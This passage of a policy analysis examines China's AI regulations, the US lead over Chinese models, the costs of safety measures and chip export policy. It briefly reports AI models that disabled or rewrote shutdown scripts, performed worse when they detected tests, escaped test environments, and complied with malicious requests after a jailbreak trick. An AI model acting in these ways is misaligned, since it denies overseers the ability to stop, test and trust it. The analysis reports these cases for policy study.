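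Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the offence. Trump's example began with a report to the government, but he did not say who made it. If investigators notice one offence in ten, an executive who weighs the odds may treat a ten-year sentence as about one year. Threats of jail could even reduce reporting, because a company that expects the Justice Department to investigate has a reason to hide its next accident. Prosecutors often encourage companies to report their own crimes by offering leniency, but this does less to encourage reports of accidents that break no law.

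Private calls also give officials more discretion than written rules do. Under a written rule, a company can find out what it may do, and a court can check whether officials applied the rule fairly. An executive who hears only that he has done "something bad with AI" doesn't know what is allowed, and a court has no rule to check the decision against. Officials could go easy on a company that supports the president and threaten one that criticises him, and nobody outside would know. There is no evidence that this happened in Trump's story, but a private call leaves no record that could rule it out.

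Rules set in advance are not ready to use either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules. It finds that the most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and outside audits, have "unstated prerequisites", so policymakers would have to introduce them in sequence. For instance, people have to agree on what an evaluation measures before an auditor can check it. A law that imposed all the requirements immediately might create a lot of paperwork without improving safety much.

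The government could use both approaches. A fairly modest rule requiring companies to report serious incidents to an agency would make enforcement work better, because investigators would no longer depend on tips and could prosecute companies for hiding incidents.

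## Does China have AI guardrails?

China has had binding rules on AI since 2022, so Trump's claim that it has no guardrails is false as he stated it. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess its security, file details of its algorithm with the government and keep banned content out of the chatbot's answers. But most of these rules cover the content AI products produce and the treatment of consumers. China has so far issued mainly guidance on the risk of models escaping human control or helping with serious attacks.

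The most important regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. It usually issues AI rules jointly with other government bodies.

| Subject | Date | Issued by | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | In force 1 March 2022 | CAC and three others | Yes |
| "Deep synthesis" (AI-made or AI-altered media) | In force 10 January 2023 | CAC and two others | Yes |
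| Generative AI services | In force 15 August 2023 | CAC and six others | Yes |
| Labels on AI-made content | In force 1 September 2025 | CAC and three others | Yes |
| Ethics review of AI work | In force spring 2026 | Ten government departments | Yes |
| AI agents | Issued 8 May 2026 | CAC and two others | No, policy guidance |
| Human-like AI | In force 15 July 2026 | CAC and four others | Yes |
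| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Issued 14 September 2026 | A national standards committee, guided by the CAC | No |

### Before the launch

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot. The main rules it has to follow are the 2023 measures on generative AI. An English translation is in the legal database AGORA, as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The company has three main tasks before the launch:

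1. **Check the training data.** The data and any underlying model must come from lawful sources. The company needs consent or another legal basis to use personal information, and it must not infringe intellectual property. If people label data by hand, it must train them and check samples of their work.
2. **Carry out a security assessment.** This applies to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is vague, but regulators treat chatbots open to the general public as falling under it.
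3. **File the algorithm.** The same services must register with the CAC. The filing system comes from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, summarise for the law firm Han Kun. Those rules also ban unfair price differences based on a customer's habits, and let users switch off personalised recommendations.

The security assessment is the hardest of the three. Mondaq describes it as a pivotal step in bringing a generative AI product to market. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, translated in AGORA, says the assessment covers the training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. The 2024 version listed 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. Reviewers put at least 1,000 test questions to the model,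 and at least 90% of its answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

No US federal law requires a check like this before a chatbot's release, and CAISI's tests are voluntary. But the Chinese assessment mainly covers banned, biased or unreliable answers, not dangerous abilities such as hacking, so a model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass.

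### After the launch

The provider remains responsible for what the chatbot produces. Article 4 of the 2023 measures bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. It also bans "fake and harmful information". A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must report them, keep records and take action against them, such as suspending their access.

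Officials can also inspect the service, and the provider must then explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. Chinese regulators therefore have a legal right to information that US officials mostly get by agreement.

China requires labels on AI-made images and video. The 2023 measures carried this requirement over from the deep synthesis rules, and the separate labelling rules of September 2025 extended it. Providers must add hidden labels to a file's metadata and, in many cases, labels that people can see or hear.

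A provider that violates the 2023 measures faces penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. They can also ask for technical measures, such as blocking, against foreign services that break the rules. Providers can also face police penalties or criminal charges.

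### Human-like AI and ethics reviews

The newest binding rules cover AI companions and other services that imitate a personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They do not apply to customer service bots, work assistants or educational services. The law firm Latham & Watkins goes through the rules article by article in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

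Providers must not encourage self-harm, manipulate users emotionally or foster dependence. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. If users show signs of addiction, the app must remind them after every two consecutive hours how long they have been using it. If someone appears suicidal, the provider must intervene and promptly notify a guardian or emergency contact.

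A provider must also submit a safety assessment to the provincial office of the CAC before launch, and another when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that it has done so. The rules are detailed and, in several respects, strict.

The fines are small for a large company. A serious violation carries a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to about $30,000 if it harms someone's life or health. An order to stop providing the service would be a greater threat.

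The ethics rules may apply earlier, at the research stage. They require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and review that work, according to Latham & Watkins. Outside experts must also review certain high-risk activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) say in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the rules turn abstract principles into procedures that officials can enforce and check. They date the rules to 2 April, while Latham & Watkins gives 20 March.

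An ethics committee could object to a dangerous experiment before a product exists. But requiring a company to hold a review does not by itself limit what it may build. A committee of the company's own staff may also struggle to stop a profitable project.

### Guidance on AI agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC and two economic ministries issued "implementation opinions" on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation. The agencies want users to keep the final say, and companies to distinguish decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those the agent may make alone. For sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require filings, tests and product recalls. Everyday office and entertainment agents would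 depend more on self-assessment and industry rules.

The opinions are closer to a work programme than a set of enforceable rules. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says the opinions require developers to become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. In the translation, however, that passage is part of a list of technology to develop, and it does not name a company or set a deadline. Much of the rest consists of plans to "explore", "study" or "improve" something, which regulators could later turn into enforceable rules.

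The ministries also want agents in factories, hospitals, courts and government offices. Geopolitechs summarises the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", and notes that catastrophic risk is not its main concern. Many Chinese experts think that scenarios in which agents escape control assume the agents have unlimited resources and permissions, and that people could limit their computing power, credit and access.

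### What the binding rules leave out

Most of China's binding AI guardrails control speech and protect consumers, through content bans, labels, privacy rules and limits on addictive design. Fewer deal with dangers from the models themselves, including help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, loss of human control, and risky uses of a model inside the company that built it.

The groups overlap. A filter that blocks terrorist content may also block instructions for making a bomb. Officials could also suspend a public service that uses a dangerous model, or inspect a provider and ask how its model works. But these rules were not designed to test whether a model can plan an attack or deceive its testers.

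The largest gap is in Article 2 of the 2023 measures, which exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a very capable model and let it write code or run experiments internally for months without a security assessment under these measures. If a Chinese company's internal agents carried out an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July by agents running on OpenAI's models, the company could still face charges under ordinary laws against hacking, but the 2023 measures would have done nothing to prevent the attack.

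The measures also do not mention open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The measures regulate services. A regulator can suspend a developer's chatbot but cannot recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

China has no general AI law yet. The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, includes an article on AI that sets broad aims, such as better ethical rules and risk monitoring, but no limits for frontier models. In August a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

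### The safety governance framework

China addresses the second group most directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the CAC's guidance and has revised it every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as "not a new hard law" and more like a toolbox of principles and countermeasures.

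The warnings have become more concrete with each version. In 2024 TC260 wrote that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In 2025 it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the 2025 version covered catastrophic risks in more depth and gave much more space to open-source models. Carnegie also described China as trying to advance frontier safety without heavy-handed regulation, which would make good testing more important.

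TC260 published the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It warns that such behaviour could make models harder to interrupt or safety test results harder to trust. It also says that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and that this could outpace human foresight and control.

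These are close to the concerns in Amodei's September essay. TC260 says AI must always remain under human control. It provides safety guidelines for developers and a framework for managing the risks of agents, and calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk. Xi had used almost the same words about human control at an AI conference in Shanghai in July.

Still, TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" of AI governance and recommends a tolerant attitude towards research. It also interprets safety broadly. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the framework lists foreign export controls as a supply chain risk alongside faulty models and stolen data. A long Chinese document about AI safety therefore may not be about the dangers that worry Amodei.

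China may add more guardrails. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun building a test for AI models, covering problems such as data leaks and made-up answers. On 4 November, four days before Trump's interview, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) summarised news reports of planned standards that would apply from the development stage and address AI escaping human control. The reports gave no timetable, but the standards could close much of the gap in the 2023 measures if they become mandatory.

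### What Chinese developers do in practice

A developer can take precautions without a law, and DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has promised some. On 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains how DeepSeek will sort new models into three levels in each of these areas:

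- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may publish it after the usual safety assessments.
- **L2:** The model equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the best models that companies keep on their own servers. It needs further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee.
- **L3:** The model equals or beats those frontier models. DeepSeek may publish its weights only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety, and the committee must approve.

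Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters it runs on its own servers, because downloaded copies do not include them. A model that DeepSeek clears for its own website will also need separate approval before people can download it, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

This is a real guardrail of the second kind, and the separate approval for downloads is sensible. But the levels are relative, so if a rival publishes a more dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek could place its own model in a lower level without making it any safer. One argument for this is that a slightly weaker model adds little danger when people can already download a stronger one. But competitors who all reason this way can raise the general level of danger together. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own teams, and outside experts join when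 necessary. 刘 doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

Tests suggest that precautions are needed. About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI, an organisation working on AI safety in China, reported an experiment in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model did so in 40% of trials without DeepSeek's filters and in 12% with them. The higher figure matters more for anyone running a downloaded copy. Researchers design such experiments to provoke the behaviour, so the results don't show how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use.

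The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a British government test environment in August. American models have done similar things, including in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, so these cases do not show that Chinese developers are more careless.

An older comparison does point to weaker safeguards. In September 2025, CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI is not a neutral judge of Chinese models, and DeepSeek has released newer ones since, but the gap was very large. The result also shows the limits of the Chinese security assessment, since a model made for a heavily regulated market was easy to misuse.

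### The reply in Global Times

The day after the interview, the Chinese newspaper Global Times asked for a response from Xiao Qian, a deputy head of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance. In its article *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), she said China had already built a fairly complete system of AI regulation, citing the rules on human-like AI and agents as examples. She noted that Trump had spoken after the midterm elections, when many Americans wanted stricter AI rules, and said it was not yet clear whether the federal government would act.

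She also said that many American technology companies see AI as a winner-takes-all contest and argue that regulation would slow innovation. In her view, the competition is not zero-sum and could become healthy.

Global Times belongs to the group that publishes *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, so it has an obvious interest in presenting China as the responsible power. The article did not repeat Trump's claim that China has no guardrails, so its readers would not have known that Xiao was contradicting him. In September the paper attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. It also published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in which Chinese experts argued that even the winner of a race could not escape the risks of AI. According to *China is ready to address AI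 risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026), China's foreign ministry issued a "sharp rebuke" of Amodei's essay on 14 September, two days after it was published.

The legal texts support Xiao on consumer products. The rules on human-like AI are specific and binding, and China has few obvious gaps in that area. Her other example is weaker because the document on agents is non-binding guidance. "Fairly complete" would be hard to defend for frontier models, because China exempts internal use and does not require a test for dangerous abilities.

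### Which version of Trump's claim is true?

If Trump meant that China does not regulate AI, he was wrong. China's rules on public chatbots are stricter than anything in US federal law. Some exist to protect the Communist Party from criticism, and many Americans would not want to copy them, but they still restrict companies and take time and money to follow. Other rules, such as those on suicidal users and children, protect people from harms that American politicians also worry about.

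Trump's claim would be more accurate if he meant that no Chinese law prevents a company from building a dangerous frontier model. The 2023 measures do not cover internal use, and the framework that addresses loss of control is not binding. The ethics reviews are a partial exception. But "no guardrails" would still be an exaggeration, because Chinese officials have described these dangers in detail and are preparing standards for them. The US federal government also relies mainly on voluntary measures to address these dangers, so this narrower version of Trump's claim would describe it almost as well.

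China's strictest rules apply when a company offers a product to the public, and probably do little to slow the training of the next model. If the United States required tests before release, Chinese companies would already face a mandatory check at the same stage, though for different things. China currently has no binding limit on training or on the internal use of models, so if the United States adopted one, Trump would have a better case that only American companies were slowing down.

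## How far ahead is the United States, and how much of its lead would safeguards cost?

The United States probably leads China in frontier models by less than the year Trump claimed. Most measurements from 2026 put the lead at between two and eight months, depending on the test and the model. Testing models before public release would shrink that lead only slightly, because a company's researchers can keep working during the tests. A rule that held back training or research at every American company would shrink it much more, and could put the country behind China if it lasted a long time.

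### Measuring the lead in months

Analysts usually measure the American lead by taking a Chinese model's score on a test and finding the first American model that scored at least as well. The lead is the time between the two releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model scored 337 on the index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. CBS broadcast Trump's remark about a one-year lead four days after Moonshot published the weights.

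China took 64 days to match a particular American model. By 3 December, 29 days later, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. This gap is the age of the American score that China's best open-weight model now matches, and it grows every day until a stronger Chinese model comes out. People can cite the 93 days to make the lead look long or the 64 days to make it look short.

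The count also depends on the starting date. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and counting from then would give only 52 days. The model already scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index at that point, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). So a Chinese company can be ahead of a leading American developer while China as a whole is behind.

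Other analysts find a somewhat longer gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. On that index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. That is a reasonable substitute for comparing China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are currently Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. But some Chinese companies also keep models closed, and if one of those is better than Kimi, these figures overstate the American lead.

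### What government testers found

CAISI runs the models itself and estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model from their successes and failures. On its scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025. At hacking, it matched a Claude model from February, about four months earlier. CAISI had previously put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind on nine tests in five fields.

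Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that CAISI had written. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on that test, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two models were much closer on a public set of graduate-level science questions, where GLM-5.2 scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%.

Questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data, which raises its score without making it more capable. Some public tests are also now so easy that all good models score near the top. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models trail by eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones.

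Hacking tests show why a single number can mislead. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when it came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute, reports tests of the model on 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The leading models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, on a company network that nobody was defending.

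Later results on hacking also suggest a gap of several months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's finding for GLM-5.3, another Z.ai model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's newest model with an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Their similar performance implies a gap of four to five months.

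| Measured by | Chinese model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release of the weights, 93 by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models in 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
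| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 5 months |

No figure in the table reaches a year. Trump's number is closer to that of Amodei, who wrote in November that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei runs one of those companies and can see models that outsiders cannot, but he also has a commercial interest in how people see the race. A year is best treated as the top of the plausible range, and four months is a better figure for planning.

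### Unreleased models, computing power and adoption

Public scores date from a model's release, but a company may have had the model for months by then and, as Raschka notes, may have already reached the same scores in private. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the true lead is longer than the public one. For example, in CAISI's July report, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations, scored 57% on a test of writing attack code, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2.

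The United States has a bigger advantage in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75% of the computing performance in its data was in the United States and about 15% in China. The data covered only 10–20% of the world's total, so the true shares may differ. Computing power is a better guide to the future than to the present, since a company with more chips can run more experiments and serve more customers.

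China does better on adoption. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones in downloads of open models, with about 17% of the total against just under 16%. Price helps, because many businesses would accept a slightly weaker model that costs less. According to Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, the best open-weight model in September was three points behind the leading closed one on an Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much.

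The White House argued in its Action Plan that the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets global standards. If so, a country with the best model could still be losing to one with a larger ecosystem.

### Delays to release and delays to research

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) distinguishes between safeguards that delay a model's public release, those that delay the company's own use of it, and those that delay training of the next model.

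Testing before public release happens after the model is finished, so the company's researchers can already be using the model and working on its successor while testers look for dangerous abilities. The company loses some revenue, customer feedback and staff time, but most of its research continues.

Blocking internal use does more damage to research, because AI does a growing share of that work and researchers lose some of its help while they wait for the newest model. The testing organisation METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

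How much a pause in training delays AI developers depends on what other work stops. If researchers spend the pause improving their methods on small models, they recover some of the lost time when the large training run begins.

A simple formula captures this:

*remaining lead = L − (d₁ × s₁ + d₂ × s₂ + …)*

*L* is the current lead in days, each *d* is the length of a delay, and each *s* is the share of frontier research that the delay stops. The table below starts from a lead of 120 days, close to Epoch AI's average. All the inputs are illustrative, and the shares in particular are guesses.

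| Safeguard | Delay (*d*) | Share of research stopped (*s*) | Cost | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release test while research continues | 30 days | 10% | 3 days | 117 days |
| Release test while all research stops | 30 days | 100% | 30 days | 90 days |
| Training pause while other research continues | 60 days | 50% | 30 days | 90 days |
| Pause in all frontier research | 60 days | 100% | 60 days | 60 days |

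The United States stays ahead in every row, so all four safeguards would meet Trump's condition. Even if the lead were only the 93 days that Raschka found in December, the harshest safeguard would leave 33 days.

If each new model faced a 30-day test, the research delays would add up. With four frontier releases a year, the delay in the first row would total 12 days a year. Release delays would not accumulate, because each model would come out 30 days later than it would have without the tests, however many models came before it.

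A release test would also make the American lead look smaller than it is. Raschka and others measure the lead by public release dates, so a 30-day test would shorten the measured lead by the full 30 days, even if it delayed research by only three. In that case, officials who used a public index to apply Trump's condition would overstate the loss tenfold. The release delay would still matter to customers, who would have to wait to use the model.

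### Anthropic's six-week pause

On 30 November 2026, in a follow-up to his September essay, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of text and other data.

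The company wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

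The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland adds that this estimate is probably slightly too low.

The main assumption behind this number is that Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can keep testing ideas and improving its existing models, then start the delayed run with better methods. In the formula above, a loss of two to three days from a 42-day delay implies a share of only 5–7%.

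The group's estimate also probably assumes very fast progress, because its forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Someone who expects slower progress, or who thinks large training runs matter more than the model assumes, would get a different answer. The estimate is still useful because it shows that a delay can set progress back very little if other work continues.

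Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Lifland expects this wait to have a larger effect than the longer pause if Anthropic keeps it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait would apply to each new model, and slower research would also mean weaker AI assistants for the next round.

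Amodei proposes an industry-wide waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates, with high uncertainty, that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later, or 37 days later with a 14-day waiting period. Both sets of estimates come from one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

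On these estimates, a 60-day wait could use up all of a four-month lead by the time superintelligence arrived, if Chinese developers kept their pace. A release test of the same length would use up far less of the lead. The law's wording would therefore matter a great deal, because "wait 60 days" could mean either.

### From one company to the whole country

Anthropic's pause is a poor guide to how much a national rule would reduce the American lead. That lead depends on the best American model, whoever makes it. If OpenAI were one month behind Anthropic and kept going, even a complete stop at Anthropic could shorten the lead by no more than about a month. A law would slow both companies, so neither could make up for the other's delay. Anthropic also chose when to pause and what work to continue. A law might take effect at a worse time for some companies and restrict more of their work.

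*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also from the AI Futures Project, proposes a much stricter rule. From January 2027, companies could devote no more than 15% of their computing power to making AI more capable. The company in the paper's example devotes 64% before the rule. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid AI progress, by a year.

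That would use up the entire lead Trump claims. If the United States started with a 120-day lead and China did not slow down, it would end up about eight months behind, which many people would call a deep second place. Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

But a slowdown in the United States would probably slow China too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If, for illustration, China lost half a day for every day the United States lost, the one-year slowdown would leave the United States about two months behind instead of eight.

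Another reason to doubt the eight-month figure is that copying helps a country catch up, but not overtake. As Chinese developers caught up, they would have less to copy and would have to make more of the advances themselves. How much this would slow them is unclear, so a government that relied on a slowdown would be taking a risk.

### Do chip sales to China fit the aim?

Selling chips to China may affect the U.S. lead more than a release test would. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run frontier models, and the United States has used export controls since October 2022 to limit China's supply. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

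The Trump administration first tightened these limits and then relaxed them. In April 2025 it began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market. It changed course in July and then agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the United States. The H200 is six to seven times as fast as the H20 at AI calculations.

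In January 2026 the Commerce Department set conditions for these sales. Officials would consider each application separately, an independent laboratory in the United States would test the chips, and Nvidia could send China no more than half as many as it sold to American customers.

The administration has given several reasons for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. Trump said the sales would support American jobs and keep the country's lead in AI, and he excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Sacks argued that if Nvidia left the Chinese market, Huawei would take it over and use the income to compete with American chipmakers worldwide.

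The argument about Huawei is the best of these, because a protected home market would help the company grow. But chip sales can keep China dependent only if Beijing allows it, and in September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. If Beijing is determined to build its own chip industry, it can buy American chips for as long as it needs them and support Huawei at the same time.

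Excluding the newest chips limits the damage, but a buyer can make up some of the difference by using more of the older ones. That takes more electricity, which China is well placed to supply, as the White House complained in its Action Plan.

The same formula can include these effects by subtracting any time that China gains. If extra chips let Chinese developers finish their next model 30 days sooner, the American lead would shrink by 30 days, ten times the reduction from the release test in the first row of the table. The 30 days are hypothetical, but they show that Trump cannot judge safety rules by their effect on the lead and ignore the effect of chip sales.

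The sales fit the aim of keeping American chips in use around the world better than the aim of staying ahead in frontier models. They could serve both aims if they held Huawei back enough to slow Chinese AI later, but that benefit is uncertain and years away, while Chinese developers can use the chips as soon as they arrive.

### Smuggling, theft and copying

Smuggling gives China chips without giving the United States any influence or revenue from the sale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of trying to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s.

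Theft of a model's weights could reduce the US lead more than safeguards would, because anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) lists 38 ways an attacker could obtain them, including bribing staff and breaking into the servers. China would still need chips to run a stolen model and skill to build the next one, but it would immediately catch up to that model.

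Employees can also take the knowledge behind a model. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China. He had taken confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train its models.

Developers can also learn from a rival's model without breaking into anything, through distillation. They put large numbers of questions to a stronger model and train their own on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation is cheaper than inventing the same abilities and probably explains part of why the gap stays at a few months, though how much is hard to say because Chinese researchers also make their own advances.

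Safeguards against theft and copying can protect the lead, even if they take time. Anthropic's pause is partly such a safeguard. Suppose the pause causes a three-day delay, the present lead is 93 days, and a theft of the weights would wipe out the whole lead. The pause would then save as much time as it lost, on average, if the extra security lowered the chance of theft by a little over three percentage points. These inputs are rough, and the calculation leaves out all safety benefits.

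## Does competition with China justify accepting AI risks?

Competition with China can justify extra AI risk only if coming second would be very bad and the safeguard in question would greatly reduce the United States' chance of coming first. A short test before release would barely change that chance, so the race is usually a weak reason to skip one. It is a better reason to reject a long halt that only American developers observe. The justification also depends heavily on whether China is racing for superintelligence, and the evidence on that is mixed.

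### The race argument

The race argument holds that a country should accept AI risks because a rival will build the technology anyway and gain from being first. It has four premises:

1. The first country to own superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage over the others.
2. China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does.
3. Safeguards slow American developers.
4. Coming second would be worse than the extra risk of going without the safeguards.

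Trump stated a version of the premise about decisive advantage in September, when he said that "whoever wins AI wins". He came close to stating the premise about China when he told Douthat that Xi was all in on superintelligence, although a leader who is all in could still slow down if his rival did. Trump's worry about "a deep second position" implies that at least some safeguards slow American developers. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) quotes him as saying that without a win "we're going to be put in a very bad position". He did not compare the harm of losing with the risks of AI, even when Douthat invited him to.

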